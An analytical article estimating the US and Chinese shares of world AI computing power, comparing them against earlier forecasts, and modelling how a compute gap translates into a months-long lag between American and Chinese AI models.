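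The United States received 60% to 63% of the world's new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that summarises Epoch's data. Over the whole period, China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power.

Chinese companies also used rented chips. If these still made up 5% of the world total in autumn, China's share of use was about 11% before the new rule.

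| Claim | Share | Closest current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, China's use to end of 2027 | 12–13% | About 14% at end of 2025; about 11% in autumn 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, advanced chips to 2027 | 15% | About 9% at end of 2025; about 6% in autumn 2026 |
| Europe 2031, current share in H100-equivalents | 5% | About 6% |

Dean's forecast is still close, but only because Chinese companies rent so much computing power. If the November rule works, the share they use will fall towards the 6% they have in China, and his forecast will be about double the actual share. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 15% already looks too high for hardware inside China. Its estimate of 75% for the United States has held up very well.

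Europe 2031 predicts that China's share will start rising, but Chinese forecasts give little support for that. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* cites a report by IDC and the server maker Inspur that projects average growth of 50% a year from 2025 to 2030. Europe 2031's figures imply that Chinese capacity grows about 76% a year in gigawatts alone, and newer chips should do more computation per watt, so computing power would grow even faster. But IDC and Inspur have just raised their forecast from 46% and may raise it again.

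### How 15% became 3 to 6 months

The scenario's short lag depends on how each country's chips are divided among developers, as well as on China's share of the world total. In its essay, the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power in 2025, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. It assumed that China would start to concentrate its chips in 2026. One national project would eventually have 10% of the world total, out of China's 15%. American companies would stay separate, and the largest would have 15% to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as the Chinese project.

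The essay doesn't show how it gets from that ratio to 3 to 6 months, but the relation between ratio and lag works here too. If leading projects increase their computing power by a factor *g* each year, a project that is behind by a ratio *r* will take this long to reach the leader's current level:

*lag in months = 12 × ln(r) ÷ ln(g)*

McGuire uses a growth rate of 4.2 times a year for the largest training runs. At that rate, a ratio of 1.5 gives a lag of 3.4 months and a ratio of 2 gives 5.8 months, almost exactly the scenario's range. The match may be a coincidence, since the AI Futures Project also accounted for espionage and differences in algorithms.

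A growth factor of 4.2 leaves out better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, included more than hardware when it estimated the American lead. Heffernan reports that it found a 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. That implies a growth factor of about 13 a year, which would be 4.2 from larger training runs multiplied by about 3 from other improvements. With this faster growth, a given shortage of chips puts a Chinese developer with equally good algorithms fewer months behind.

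| China's share of world computing power | Share held by its largest project | American leader's advantage | Lag if *g* = 4.2 | Lag if *g* = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, two thirds of it concentrated | 10% | 1.5–2 times | 3–6 months | 2–3 months |
| 10%, two thirds of it concentrated | 6.7% | 2.25–3 times | 7–9 months | 4–5 months |
| 5%, two thirds of it concentrated | 3.3% | 4.5–6 times | 13–15 months | 7–8 months |
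| Any share, not concentrated | 1% | 15–20 times | 23–25 months | 13–14 months |

Cutting China's share to a third increases the lag by about 9 months on the slower assumption and 5 on the faster one. The lag depends more on how much of China's computing power is concentrated in one developer. There is little sign that China has started a national project of the kind *AI 2027* describes. The same conference speaker said that the country had 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. DeepSeek's reported order of 160,000 Ascends, though large for Huawei, would be about 0.2% of the world's computing power. The last row, in which the largest Chinese developer has 1%, is therefore closest to the real situation, and its ratio of 15 to 20 is close to the 16 that the Institute for Progress used.

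### How far behind are Chinese models?

The measured lag is much shorter than the last row suggests. The Institute for Progress puts it at about 6.5 months, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two other estimates from 2026 are similar but narrower in scope. Epoch AI estimates four months for open models, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks.

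Other comparisons don't convert easily into months. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026, using ratings from Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. The percentage means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. The ratings were 1,503 and 1,464, and a 39-point difference means people preferred the American model about 56% of the time. That gap is small, but Arena mostly measures which answers people like rather than which model can finish difficult work. A joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models on cyber tasks.

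If the 6.5-month estimate is right, the lag was only slightly longer than *AI 2027* predicted. The prediction was close partly by luck. China had less computing power than the AI Futures Project assumed and hadn't concentrated it, but other advantages made up most of the difference.

The biggest of these may be distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation eliminates about half of the 13-month lead that American hardware would otherwise give. It is cheap because the American company has already paid for the hard part, finding out how to produce good answers. American officials and companies have accused Moonshot and others of distilling American models without permission, and the Chinese embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

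Ideas also spread quickly. The AI Futures Project notes that developers learn from published papers, from using competitors' models and from hiring their researchers. This keeps the algorithms on both sides similar. Without this spread of ideas, a lack of chips would delay China far more.

Chinese developers also appear to have trained models on better chips than China makes. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. They can't show whether the developers smuggled or rented the chips. Either way, the quality of Chinese models is poor evidence of the quality of Ascend chips.

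### Would the lag stay small if AI did the research?

Each of these advantages could weaken once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Distillation requires access to the leading model, which competitors would lack if an American company used its best model mainly for its own research and released it late or never. The company would probably also stop publishing its methods.

Computing power would also matter more if AI systems did the research. Today a developer can partly make up for a shortage of chips with talented researchers. With AI researchers, their number would depend on how many copies a company could run, and their experiments would need chips too. The AI Futures Project modelled a case in which AI multiplies the research workforce by 1,000, with every copy as good as the best human, and found that progress would be only 25 times faster because experiments would still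 be slow. It concluded that even if China had two to four times as much human talent, it would hardly matter in such a race.

China's older hardware is especially poor for running AI agents. Epoch rates a GB300 at eight times an H200 for this work. The difference is much larger than in 8-bit arithmetic because agents must keep very long texts in memory. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Blackwell chips make up half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for running agents. Apart from smuggled chips, there are almost no Blackwells in China. The real difference could be smaller, because Epoch's index doesn't account for software, and a GB300 reached only about half of its calculated speed in a test with Kimi K3.

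A lag of a few months could become very large under these conditions. Suppose an American company reached the 25-fold speed-up 6.5 months before its Chinese competitor and kept the results to itself. Before the competitor could begin to accelerate, the American company would make as much progress as 13.5 years would bring at today's pace. This is an extreme case, and progress would probably speed up in stages. Still, it shows why a small lag in 2026 is a poor guide to the lag after AI research is largely automated.

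China could keep up for longer if it got access to American models. American companies earn money by selling access to their models, and customers would value one good enough to do AI research. If the companies sold access to such a model, Chinese developers might use it for their own research. Spies could also steal a finished model, as they do in *AI 2027*, so China would not have to train its own. China would still need enough chips to run many copies, and it would have fewer if the November rule cut off the ones it rents.

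The AI Futures Project expects secrets to keep leaking through 2027 and 2028, because security strict enough to stop the leaks would drive researchers away and slow a company down. That argument applies less to a company whose researchers are mostly AI systems, since they can't resign and join a competitor.
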